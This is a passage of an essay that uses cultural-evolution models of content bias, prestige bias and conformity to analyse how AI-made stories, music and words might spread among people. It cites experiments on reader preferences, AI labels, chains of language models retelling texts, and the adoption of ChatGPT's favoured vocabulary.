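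| AI against human writers | Expert readers: odds ratio | Expert readers: AI wins | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closeness of style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness of style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

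The clearest result in favour of human work comes from expert readers, who preferred human excerpts to prompted AI on quality nearly three times out of four. Clichés explain part of this preference. Fine-tuning removed many of the AI's quirks and led the experts to mildly prefer its excerpts. The three models date from 2024, so the experts' low opinion of prompted AI may not apply to current models. General readers preferred AI on quality whether it was prompted or fine-tuned, although they scarcely agreed with one another about which excerpts were better.

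The human writers lost in a narrow test. They were imitating another author, which most of them would not choose to do, and 450 words are too few to test whether a plot holds together. The fine-tuned model had also learned its style from every book the target author had published, so the writing that readers preferred still derived partly from a human author. But the method is cheap, with a median cost of $81 per author, and its output is hard to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, so estimates of the machine-made share of the web could miss much of the writing that readers like best.

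In principle, a win rate q implies a value for s. If a person choosing between one tune of each kind picks the machine-made one with probability q, then 1 + s = q/(1 − q). A win rate of 70 per cent gives s = 1.33, and at that value fine-tuned fiction would take 11 rounds to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of what people copy. The same formula gives s = −0.64 for prompted AI among expert readers. Neither number is a forecast, because a reader in the experiment must choose one of two excerpts, whereas a reader in a bookshop can ignore both, follow a friend's advice or decline to buy a novel by a machine. The comparisons are better evidence of whether s is positive or negative for a particular audience than of its size.

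More recently, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI stories in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, using 333 participants and 427 stories. Each story took six stages: one contributor planned it, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. A separate group of non-expert judges rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones. The all-AI stories were also more alike. Because a different person handled each stage of the human stories, a single author with a clear idea might have done better.

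Li and colleagues then put one human into an otherwise all-AI chain. When a person did the planning, the stories were rated as creative as the all-AI ones and were more diverse, and the later AI stages did not erase this added diversity. When a person did the revising, diversity also rose but creativity fell. People tended to cut or transform what they received, whereas the AI agents preserved and elaborated it. The stories that judges liked best therefore did not depend on excluding people. A story that a person planned and a machine wrote is hard to classify in the terms used so far, and a preference for it is not straightforwardly a preference for machine-made content.

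### What language models keep when they retell a story

Machines also pass on variants they did not originate, and they pass on some more than others. Psychologists have long studied this in humans with transmission chains, a laboratory form of the telephone game in which each participant retells the previous one's version. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the materials from five such studies to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and tracked which details survived. They registered their predictions in advance and ran five chains, generally of three steps, for each experiment.

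The model's summaries tended to keep the same kinds of content that people had favoured. They retained about 6 percentage points more of the stereotype-consistent details than of the inconsistent ones in the case of gender, and about 12 points more of the negative details than of the positive ones. In a story about a flight to Australia, the summaries were more likely to mention a neighbour with a nasty cold than an upgrade to business class. When a man "took" an old woman's bag, they tended to present him as a thief. The advantage was 32 points for social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, and 52 points for warnings of danger in a report on a product. In the fifth experiment, which used invented creation myths, negative, social and biologically counterintuitive details (such as a character's chin hairs turning into spiders) together had an advantage of 8 points over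 the rest.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the pattern to the training text, in which people had already preserved more of what appealed to them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* further infers that if models trained on the internet have these biases, the biases psychologists find in the laboratory probably also operate in real culture. The inference is plausible, but it depends on the training text being the source of the models' biases.

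The model did not match people exactly. It retained gossip better than other social information, while people had retained both equally well. It also favoured stereotype-consistent details from the first step, while people had at first favoured inconsistent ones. Human results also vary. In the first experiment of *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, stereotype-consistent details built up along chains of people but still did not outnumber the inconsistent ones by the end. The strength of a bias, the number of people who share it and the number of retellings all affect how much it shapes what gets passed on.

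Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of these biases to persist in later models. More recent results are mixed, and they don't directly replicate the earlier experiments because both the tasks and the models changed. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeating each chain 100 times. One set of chains began with a post about leaving a job, written in an angry, anxious, disgusted, joyful or hopeful tone. When the model wrote for another AI, anxiety survived in 96 per cent of chains, anger in 94 and joy in 89, so these three tones showed little bias towards negative or positive emotion. Disgust survived in only 4 per cent, and most of the disgusted posts became hopeful.

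After 100 steps, 96 per cent of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious. This fell to 27 per cent after one final step, in which the model was told to share the message with a human reader, and more than half of the anxious posts became hopeful. The 2023 experiment set good and bad events against each other in a single story, while this one followed the tone of a whole post, so both findings can be right. Still, together they make it unsafe to assume that machines will go on amplifying bad news as people do. The companies that train the models and the people who write the instructions can reverse the bias.

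### Choosing a variant and reshaping it

The recursion for p covers singers who choose between fixed tunes. It leaves out singers who half-remember a tune and rebuild it, perhaps towards one of Sperber's attractors. Researchers can observe such rebuilding under controlled conditions in chains of language models.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured attractors in chains of 50 steps, using six models and 20 starting texts. They scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and for each property fitted a straight line, final score = a + b × initial score. The slope b shows how much of the initial difference between texts remains at the end, from nearly all when b is near 1 to almost none when it is near 0. The attractor's position is a/(1 − b), the score that would no longer change, and its strength is 1 − b. For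 example, with the invented values a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, a text that starts at 1 moves to 0.6 after one chain and 0.52 after a second, approaching 0.5.

The attraction was stronger in more open-ended tasks. It was strongest when the models had to continue a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they only rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly fell towards zero. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. Two Llama models drove positivity towards two separate values, which a single straight line cannot describe, so the reported attractor for those cases is at best a summary.

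Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains show the same kind of pull in a newer model. They wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from absurdly cautious to absurdly certain, scoring between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had settled near 4.4. The model had made cautious claims bolder and bold claims more cautious, which choosing among fixed variants could not do.

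In other chains, the model also favoured some arguments over others. When one text contained four arguments about a policy, the model kept 25 per cent of the key points from those the researchers had classed as strong and 14 per cent from the weak ones. The gap nearly vanished when the model retold each argument separately. Retelling a text with several arguments therefore involves choosing among them as well as reshaping them, and an experiment needs both conditions to separate the two effects.

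*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports a comparable drift in pictures when systems alternate between describing an image and drawing from the description. It compares this drift to how people change stories. Frederic Bartlett, who pioneered transmission chains, found that people simplify a story, sharpen a few details and fit the rest to what they already know. People can also converge without machines. In *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, participants recalled a story over five days, and their versions ended up more alike when the story had the familiar structure of Cinderella than when its structure was unfamiliar. With machines, millions of people can now send their stories through the same few models, and so towards the same few attractors.

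Repeated generation does not always lead to convergence. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase sentences repeatedly or translate them back and forth. Some chains fell into a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended. Diversity could rise or fall, depending partly on the starting sentence and on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Training each model on the output of the last is a different process, but it can also have an attractor, a state that the output tends toward. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), five lineages of models trained this way grew more alike over ten generations, and filtering the output for quality slowed the convergence.

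Reshaping can displace human variants even if people prefer them. To see how, add a conversion step to the recursion, again as an illustration. After the singers have chosen, a fraction c of those with the human tune ask an AI system to improve it and go on singing the result, which counts as machine-made for this purpose. If nobody has a preference and c is 2 per cent, the human share falls from 99 to 1 per cent in about 228 rounds. If singers prefer the human tune, so that s is negative, the two forces can balance at

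p = c/(−s)

With c = 0.02 and s = −0.05, the machine-made share settles at 40 per cent. If c equals or exceeds the strength of the preference, the human tune disappears, even though everyone who compares the two likes it better.

Reshaping a text can also change how much people prefer it. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave groups of about 200 people either the original texts or the versions that came out of the chains. Readers of a relayed news story answered 42 per cent of factual questions correctly, against 81 per cent for the original. Yet readers found the relayed passages about sweeteners more credible and were more willing to share them. Willingness to share the cautious passage rose from 3.19 to 4.20 on a seven-point scale. The originals were easy to improve on because the researchers had deliberately made them extreme, and the results for personal posts were less favourable to the machine.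 Readers judged the relayed versions of both an unemotional and a highly emotional post to be much less genuine, though they were somewhat more willing to share the relayed version of the unemotional post than the original.

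## Prestige bias: whom people copy, and whether they know the source

Singers choose whom to learn from as well as which tunes to learn. A newcomer who wants to learn "The Two Brothers" will probably go to the singer everyone else goes to hear, and may learn that singer's tune even if a neighbour's has a better refrain. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White gave the standard explanation of this habit in *The evolution of prestige* (2001).

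In the theory of prestige bias, learners gain by copying skilled people but often cannot tell who is skilled. A man who hunts large, widely scattered animals may bring home nothing for weeks through bad luck, so his recent catch is a poor guide to his ability. Some learners still work out who the good hunters are, and they flatter those hunters and do them favours so they can stay close and watch. Once this behaviour is common, a newcomer can copy whoever receives the most attention and deference instead of judging skill himself. Since nobody is sure which of a good hunter's habits make him good, learners tend to copy many of them, including useless ones such as wearing a magic charm.

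Prestige in this sense is deference that people give freely, unlike dominance, which is deference given out of fear to someone who may not be worth learning from. Success bias is copying people whose results the learner has seen. A singer shows success bias if she copies the winner of a contest she judged, and prestige bias if she copies whoever draws the largest crowd.

Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) review the evidence for the theory in *Prestige-biased social learning* and find it mixed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters' reputations predicted three of four measures of hunting ability. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, researchers found no significant link between a man's standing and his knowledge of medicinal plants, though their measure of standing partly reflected formal office.

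In the most useful experiment in the review, by Atkisson and colleagues, participants designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. In the first two, players could see how long others had spent looking at each design, and they were more likely to copy the designs that had drawn more attention. In the third, they could also see each design's score. The theory predicts that players would then ignore attention and follow the scores, but they used both about equally, even though attention was unrelated to success in this game.

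### Manufactured popularity

Learners can infer prestige from a person's appearance and manner, such as age, confidence or a good suit, and from how other people treat that person. Jiménez and Mesoudi consider the second kind of sign much harder to fake. That is surely right in a village, where a singer who wanted a false crowd would have to get neighbours to give up their evenings.

On a platform, the learner sees only a number, such as a play or follower count. A program can play a track thousands of times overnight, and a follower count does not show whether the followers are people or whether they ever listened. People usually fake plays to earn royalties, which Wendel notes that Deezer withholds when it detects manipulation, but fake plays also create a prestige cue. The behavior of the arrowhead players suggests that such a cue could influence whom people copy even if it is worthless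 as evidence of quality.

A genuine listener count can also mislead. The Velvet Sundown, a band on Spotify, passed a million monthly listeners in 2025 before its operators confirmed that the music was AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Those listeners may all have been real, but a newcomer who saw the number would have taken it as a sign that a million people admired some human musicians. Spotify has since introduced a verification badge, which it withholds from profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists.

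### A weight for the source

The lottery model from the previous section needs only one more number to include the source. Suppose, as an illustration, that a learner who knows a tune to be machine-made gives its singer w times as many tickets as its appeal alone would earn. Each singer of the human tune still has one ticket, and each singer of the machine-made tune now has w(1 + s). Therefore

new odds = w(1 + s) × old odds

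The machine-made tune loses ground whenever w is less than 1/(1 + s). If its content advantage s is 0.1, that threshold is about 0.91, so a discount of a tenth for known machine origin is enough to outweigh the advantage. With w = 0.9, the odds shrink by 1 per cent a round, and a tune that starts at 50 per cent takes about 109 rounds to fall to 25 per cent. If nobody knew its origin, it would rise from 50 to 75 per cent in about 12 rounds. A larger advantage takes a larger discount to outweigh. The 70 per cent win rate for fine-tuned fiction implied s = 1.33, which only a w below 0.43 would outweigh.

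A respected machine has a w above 1. If w = 1.2, a machine-made tune that singers like 10 per cent less than the human one still gains share, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which is above 1.

The discount applies only to learners who know the source. Let k be the fraction of learners who do. While the machine-made tune is rare, each round multiplies its odds by about (1 + s)(1 − k + kw). With s = 0.1 and w = 0.8, the tune spreads unless at least about 45 per cent of learners know its source. This knowledge also tends to fade as the tune is passed on. Once a well-liked local singer has taken it up, the next learner hears it from her and associates it with her prestige.

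People often only suspect that a text is machine-generated. In October 2026, days after giving its award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding. The detector score was enough to cast doubt on a prize, which is one of the strongest prestige cues a story can have.

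### The same work under two labels

An experimenter can measure w separately from s by showing people the same work under different labels. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, describe a 2024 experiment that varied whether pop and electronic dance songs were made by humans or AI, and whether listeners were told. When they weren't told, listeners said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human ones. Disclosure reduced both their stated likelihood of replaying an AI song and what they would pay to hear it, mainly among pop listeners. In the terms used here, s was positive and w was below 1. An earlier experiment by the same team, using only electronic dance music, found no penalty for the AI label.

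Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played eight piano clips to 300 Americans. Four were by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, and four were by the composing program AIVA, which had used the human pieces as models. Some listeners saw a given clip labelled "Composer: Human" and others saw it labelled "Composer: AI". Listeners imagined a story during 57 per cent of the clips with the human label and 50 per cent of those with the AI label. On a six-point scale, their average rating of how engaging the story was came to 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The actual composer made no significant difference. If imagining a story were the same as adopting a tune, the 57 and 50 per cent figures would imply a w of about 0.75, but a listener can do either without the other.

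Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe came closer to measuring copying in *Liking Without Endorsing*. When asked in general, 88 per cent of people said they preferred human-made music, yet after listening for a minute they rated a song just as highly with an AI label as with a human one, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). But they were 15 to 25 per cent less willing to replay the AI-labelled song, explore the artist or share it. This gap between liking and sharing matters for the model because only sharing passes a song on. If behaviour fell in the same proportion, w would lie between 0.75 and 0.85, which would cancel a content advantage of 18 to 33 per cent. However, participants only said how willing they were, and did not have to share anything.

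Labels seem to matter for creative writing as well. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of their work, reports that in 14 of the experiments, participants rated a text significantly lower when they believed it was AI-made. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect on enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend when 254 people read a story of about 200 words. Their sample was small enough to miss a modest penalty, so the 16 experiments should probably count for more.

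Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label had no significant effect on persuasion or on intentions to share, although 94.6 per cent of those who saw one believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), however, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy in a representative sample of British adults. Readers may judge a political argument on its reasons and a poem partly on its author, in which case w would be close to 1 for arguments and lower for poems.

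The value of w also varies within the arts. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which an AI label lowered liking for human-sounding classical pieces but had no consistent effect on electronic ones. Hedrih (2025), in *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias*, reports that listeners in Singapore felt more happiness, awe and energy from pop songs labelled as AI-made than from those labelled as human-made, although AI had made all of them. A meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, found a small average penalty for AI in how much people liked a picture and a moderate one in how meaningful they found it. Results varied widely between studies and with the age of the audience.

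#### Why the label matters

These experiments test whether people value a work less when it is labelled as AI-made. They don't strictly test prestige, because the label "human" doesn't name anyone whom others admire. One likely reason people value AI-labelled work less is that they think it took less effort. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write, and readers who inferred more effort enjoyed a story more, even among those who saw the AI label. Wu and Holmes suggest that intention matters, since their listeners heard less of an attempt to communicate in the AI-labelled pieces.

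Field data from TikTok fit the idea about effort. In *Made with AI* (2025), Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully studied engagement after the platform introduced AI disclosures, and also ran a series of experiments. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports a field sample of 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and a 7 to 8 per cent drop in likes. Viewers felt less connected to creators who disclosed AI use because they inferred less effort, and the penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed hard to use. If likes stand in for adoption, w would be 0.92 or 0.93, slightly too high to cancel an s of 0.1.

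*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. Likes vary so much between posts that only a very large sample would reveal a gap of 7 per cent. Creators applied all but one of the labels themselves, and those who disclose may differ from those who don't.

In the same study, 58 per cent of the AI content had no label in one round of collection and 41 per cent had none in the next. Labelling only some content can make the rest seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work in which putting warnings on some disputed content made items without warnings more credible. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only if readers believed the set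 included both human and AI profiles.

When works are unlabelled, people guess whether a human or a machine made them. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tended to credit the pictures they liked to humans, whatever the true source. The study could not establish whether liking a picture led people to think a human had made it, or the reverse. Either way, people are least likely to apply the discount to the machine-made works with the largest s.

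### Surveys and blind tests

Surveys that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos show that people are far from able to apply a discount unaided. Each survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries. In the 2025 survey, Wendel reports, 97 per cent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. The roughly 3 per cent who passed are fewer than guessing would produce, since someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight. Either the songs misled people or the scoring counted "not sure" as a failure. Three songs are also too few to represent AI music in general.

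About 80 per cent of respondents wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music in 2025, and in 2026 the same share wanted them on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. People can want to know how music was made and still be willing to listen to it. In 2026, Deezer found that 61 per cent of streaming users would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, while 41 per cent would like to filter it out. American attitudes are less favourable on balance. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that 44 per cent were less interested in music made with the help of generative AI and 24 per cent were more interested.

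These answers all concern AI music as a category, and such answers predict behaviour poorly when people cannot recognise an AI track. Most new Deezer users who had an AI track in their playlists had presumably never decided to accept AI music. Edelblum and Poe's listeners knew, or thought they knew, whether the music was AI-made, yet within a minute their ratings no longer showed a preference for human music, although they were still more willing to replay and share it.

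Deezer's planned switch for removing AI music from search results should give a better measure, since listeners have to give something up to use it. In 2025, 45 per cent of streaming users said they wanted such a filter. If far fewer turn it on, part of the gap will be due to inertia, because many people never change a setting, but the comparison will at least include a choice listeners made.

### Machine text in the web of links

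Links between websites are roughly comparable to deference between people, on a much larger scale. The search-engine measure PageRank scores a domain by how many others link to it, giving more weight to links from domains that are themselves widely linked to. Henrich and Gil-White's newcomer similarly judges people by watching whom others attend to. Visokay and colleagues used PageRank to divide the web into six tiers. In August 2026, 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central domains contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, against 27.5 per cent on the least central. The gap is almost as large, at 11.1 against 26.7 per cent, when language, page length and type of address are held equal.

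Centrality is a poor measure of esteem, so the low share of machine text in the top tier is weak evidence that prestigious sources are resisting it. That tier has only about 900 domains, most of them platforms and infrastructure such as WordPress.org, Wix and Vimeo. A bakery's website may link to Wix because it was built with Wix, not because the baker admires anything written there. The next tier down includes more of the universities, newspapers and public bodies that people might respect, and its share of machine text is also low, at 13.2 per cent. This is better evidence of resistance, but each page takes the rank of its whole domain, so an obscure page at a famous university counts as central.

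The direction of causation is also unclear. Respected institutions may avoid AI text to protect their reputations, or may have more pages that date from before ChatGPT. Readers might withhold links from sites that use AI text, although one of the lowest-ranked examples, a dog-walking service in Louisville, had few links to begin with. The ranking also does not measure whom readers copy.

### Learning words from ChatGPT

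The discussion so far has treated the machine as a source that people discount. People might instead treat it as a model in Henrich and Gil-White's sense, a source they learn from because it seems to be a good guide to how things are done. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this in speech. Someone who says "delve" in unscripted conversation has presumably adopted the word, whereas its appearance in an essay may mean only that ChatGPT wrote the essay.

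They identified words ChatGPT uses unusually often by having it polish thousands of human texts written before its release and comparing the versions. Then they counted how often people said those words. Academic talks on YouTube showed the pattern, but academics often read from notes, so the 2026 revision of the paper relies mainly on podcasts and keeps 360,445 talks as a replication. From 1.4 million podcast episodes, the team kept 824,634 in which at least two people took turns speaking and a classifier using only the audio labelled the speech as spontaneous.

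A synthetic control estimates how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. It is a weighted blend of words that ChatGPT does not favour, with the weights chosen so that the blend closely tracks "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. Thirteen to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than the control predicted (95 per cent interval 22 to 63). The rise was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

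When the team tested 28 earlier months as if each were the release date, the favoured words showed no comparable change, which suggests that ChatGPT did not just pick up words already coming into fashion. "Delve" also did not rise because people were talking about AI, as "prompt" did. The classifier is about 90 per cent accurate, so some scripted speech remains, and a host who has just read notes written by ChatGPT may repeat a word without adopting it permanently. Speakers may also have learned the words from other people, in which case they copied those people, though ChatGPT would still be the origin.

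An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that people learn word choices directly from chatbots. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58 per cent of the time and the other one 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent of participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

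It is less clear that people copied the words out of respect for the machine. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people hear ChatGPT's words as articulate and authoritative, which may be true of "delve" but hardly of "mug". People pick up words from human partners to a similar extent, and the experiment had no human partner for comparison. We would expect this result if w were close to 1, with learners copying a machine about as much as they copy anyone they talk to. Yakura and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people readily defer to algorithms on tasks that require skill but resist them on matters of identity, so w could well be above 1 for a chess move and below 1 for a ballad.

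The later history of "delve" may show what happens when people learn the source. Its use peaked around mid-2024, as the press and social media were making it notorious as a sign of AI writing. It then fell below the level predicted from the control, by 15 per cent in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent in a sample across all categories. Speakers may have avoided the word for fear of sounding like a chatbot. However, OpenAI's newer models had also stopped favouring it, and later versions removed it from texts they edited, so people came across it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls. If words that newer models have dropped but that never became notorious only drifted back to their old level, avoidance would be the likelier reason that "delve" fell further.

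## Frequency dependence: copying the common and seeking the rare

A newcomer who cannot judge the tunes for "The Two Brothers" or the people who sing them can still notice which tune is more common. Copying whatever is common helps it stay common, which protects human-made culture at first and machine-made culture after a takeover. Some people instead prefer what is rare, and that preference can keep both kinds in circulation.

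### What counts as conformity

In models of cultural evolution, a conformist adopts the majority variant more often than its share alone would give. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which anyone who goes along with the majority is conforming. If 70 of 100 singers have the old tune, a newcomer who copies one of them at random has a 70 per cent chance of learning it. Most such newcomers join the majority, but the tune's expected share stays at 70 per cent. A conformist has a more than 70 per cent chance of learning the tune, so its expected share grows.

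*Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* distinguishes disproportionate copying of the majority from two looser senses of conformity, a simple preference for the majority option and a pressure strong enough to overturn what someone already prefers. Solomon Asch's experiments concern this pressure. *The illusion of conformity* recounts that people judging the length of lines on their own were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but over a third went along with actors who all gave the same wrong answer. This is strong evidence about unanimous groups, but it doesn't settle whether someone facing a 60 per cent majority joins it more than 60 per cent of the time, which is the information the models require.

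In Boyd and Richerson's rule for conformity, a learner meets three singers at random, the smallest number that can produce a majority. If all three sing the same tune, the learner adopts it. If they split two to one, random copying would give the learner a 2/3 chance of adopting the majority tune, and conformity raises this to 2/3 + D/3. The strength of conformity, D, runs from 0 for random copying to 1 for always following the majority.

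A learner meets two singers of the machine-made tune and one of the human tune with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the reverse with probability 3p(1 − p)². Conformity adds D/3 to the machine-made tune's chances in one case and subtracts it in the other. The net effect is

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

*Model 5*, part of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, works through all eight combinations. The factor 2p − 1 is negative when a minority of singers hold the machine-made tune and positive when a majority do. With D = 0.2, a tune held by 60 per cent of singers gains only about one percentage point in a round, but the gains accumulate. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows that even weak conformity eventually brings the initially more common variant to 100 per cent.

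### A threshold for takeover

Now let the machine-made tune also have a content advantage, s. When s is small, content bias alone raises p by about sp(1 − p) a round. Adding conformity gives, as an illustration for small effects,

change in p ≈ p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

The share stops changing when the bracket equals zero, which happens at

p* = ½(1 − s/D)

With D = 0.2 and s = 0.1, p* is 25 per cent. A machine-made tune that starts at 20 per cent falls to 1 per cent in about 50 rounds, even though singers who compare the two slightly prefer it. One that starts at 30 per cent reaches half of the singers in 19 rounds and 99 per cent in 38. If s is at least as large as D, the machine-made tune spreads from any starting share.

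Under content bias alone, the starting share affects only how long a takeover takes. With conformity, it also determines whether a takeover happens, which favours human culture because it started first. If one of 100 singers has just begun to sing a new tune with a 10 per cent advantage, the tune has about an 18 per cent chance of taking over without conformity and about a 0.3 per cent chance with conformity at D = 0.2.

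After a takeover, the same force protects the machine-made tune. Suppose singers tire of its refrain and come to prefer the human tune, so that s becomes −0.1. The threshold rises to 75 per cent, but the machine-made tune is at 99 per cent and stays dominant. The human tune could recover only if more than a quarter of the singers took it up at about the same time, or if people came to dislike the machine-made tune enough to take s below −0.2. A temporary advantage could therefore have lasting effects, and so could the release of enough machine-made tunes to push their share over the threshold.

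In small groups, chance can carry a tune past the threshold. Among 100 singers, drift typically moves a share of 20 per cent by four percentage points in a round, while the two biases together move it by a third of a point. A machine-made tune that starts at 20 per cent, below the threshold, still takes over about 32 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 singers, it almost never does.

*Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Henrich 2001) combines the same two forces in a model, and its formula for the point at which an innovation takes off has the same form as p*. Henrich wanted to explain why many innovations spread slowly for years and then quickly. Among farmers in Iowa, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20 per cent and six more to reach 99 per cent. If a constant advantage had produced the later pace throughout, only about 3 farmers in 100,000 would have been growing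 it at the start of those nine years. Henrich also cites a rule of thumb among people who promote innovations, that subsidies become unnecessary once 20 to 30 per cent of potential adopters have joined.

Better seed, lower prices or seeing a neighbour's harvest could also have sped up adoption, so the shape of the curve alone is modest evidence for conformity. The 25 per cent figure follows from the invented values of s and D, so it has no special significance.

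The formula also assumes that learners sample the whole population. If 15 per cent of the town but 60 per cent of one choir have adopted the machine-made tune, and the choir's members learn only from one another, the tune will probably take over the choir. The order in which people meet can matter too. *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants* (Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which every agent eventually met every other, but groups converged more slowly when the order of meetings kept parts of them separate for longer.

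### A taste for the rare

If D is negative, people copy the rarer variant disproportionately often. With D = −0.2 and s = 0.1, the formula for p* gives 75 per cent, but the share now moves towards that point instead of away from it. The machine-made tune gains from its appeal below 75 per cent, but above that the human tune's rarity more than makes up for its weaker refrain. The table shows where the machine-made tune ends up in a large population when s = 0.1.

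| Frequency-dependent bias | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity (D = 0.2) | Dies out | Takes over |
| None (D = 0) | Takes over | Takes over |
| Taste for the rare (D = −0.2) | Settles at 75% | Settles at 75% |

A taste for the rare also makes the machine-made tune spread faster, because that tune is the rare one at first. It goes from 1 per cent to half of the singers in about 22 rounds, compared with 48 if it spread through its appeal alone. But the same taste also secures the human tune a minority of singers, which would disappear if s reached 0.2.

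This is one way to understand the hope that human-made work will command a premium once machine-made work is everywhere. In the example, the human tune has a 10 per cent disadvantage when the two tunes are equally common and a 6 per cent advantage when the machine-made tune reaches a 90 per cent share. A listener who would prefer a human singer however common machine-made songs are has a different motive, better represented by a lower s or by the discount w for known machine origin. To separate these motives, an experiment would have to change both the label on a song and how common listeners believe machine-made songs to be.

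The premium protects human work only if people treat "human-made" as the rare trait. Someone who is just tired of this month's tune will be equally happy with a new one from the AI system, which can supply one every day. That listener wants novelty, which is easily confused with rarity, but a centuries-old tune known to only one singer is rare without being new.

Novelty seems to matter in dog breeding. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, developed a way to infer frequency dependence from records of how variants' frequencies changed over time. In a century of purebred dog registrations, each year's newest breeds outgrew the previous ones by about 1 per cent a year, which reproduces the booms and busts familiar to dog fanciers. Under the rule with a constant negative D, frequencies settle down, so there are no busts. Boom-and-bust fashion needs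 a continuing supply of new variants, which cheap machine output could provide.

Novelty is not always an advantage, even for baby names, which parents choose to be distinctive. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) found fewer moderately popular names and more very popular ones in South Australia than random copying predicts. A preference for new names would make this mismatch worse. A bias against them could explain it, though the analysis did not rigorously fit a model with that bias.

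### How far people conform

Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) tested the conformist rule's assumptions most directly in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*. They recruited 101 people, mostly students, and kept the 74 who passed attention checks. In the first of two experiments, participants saw between two and six lines for three seconds and picked the longest. They then saw the real choices of the others in their group of 5 to 11 people and answered again, earning money only for the second answer.

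Muthukrishna and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's responses and classed the person as conformist if the curve was steep enough. In one experiment, 97 per cent of participants were conformist. In the other, which used only two lines and replaced some of the group's answers with random ones, the figure was 85 per cent, or 91 per cent after adjusting for the random answers. Nobody in either experiment favoured rare answers.

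A curve can be steep even if people don't copy the majority more often than its share. With two lines, a participant who saw 80 per cent of the others choose one had an estimated 59 per cent chance of choosing it. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that participants were also relying on their own first judgement. The estimate also leaves out people who chose the line both times, so it understates how many ended up with it. For both reasons, the 97 per cent figure can't be turned into a value of D.

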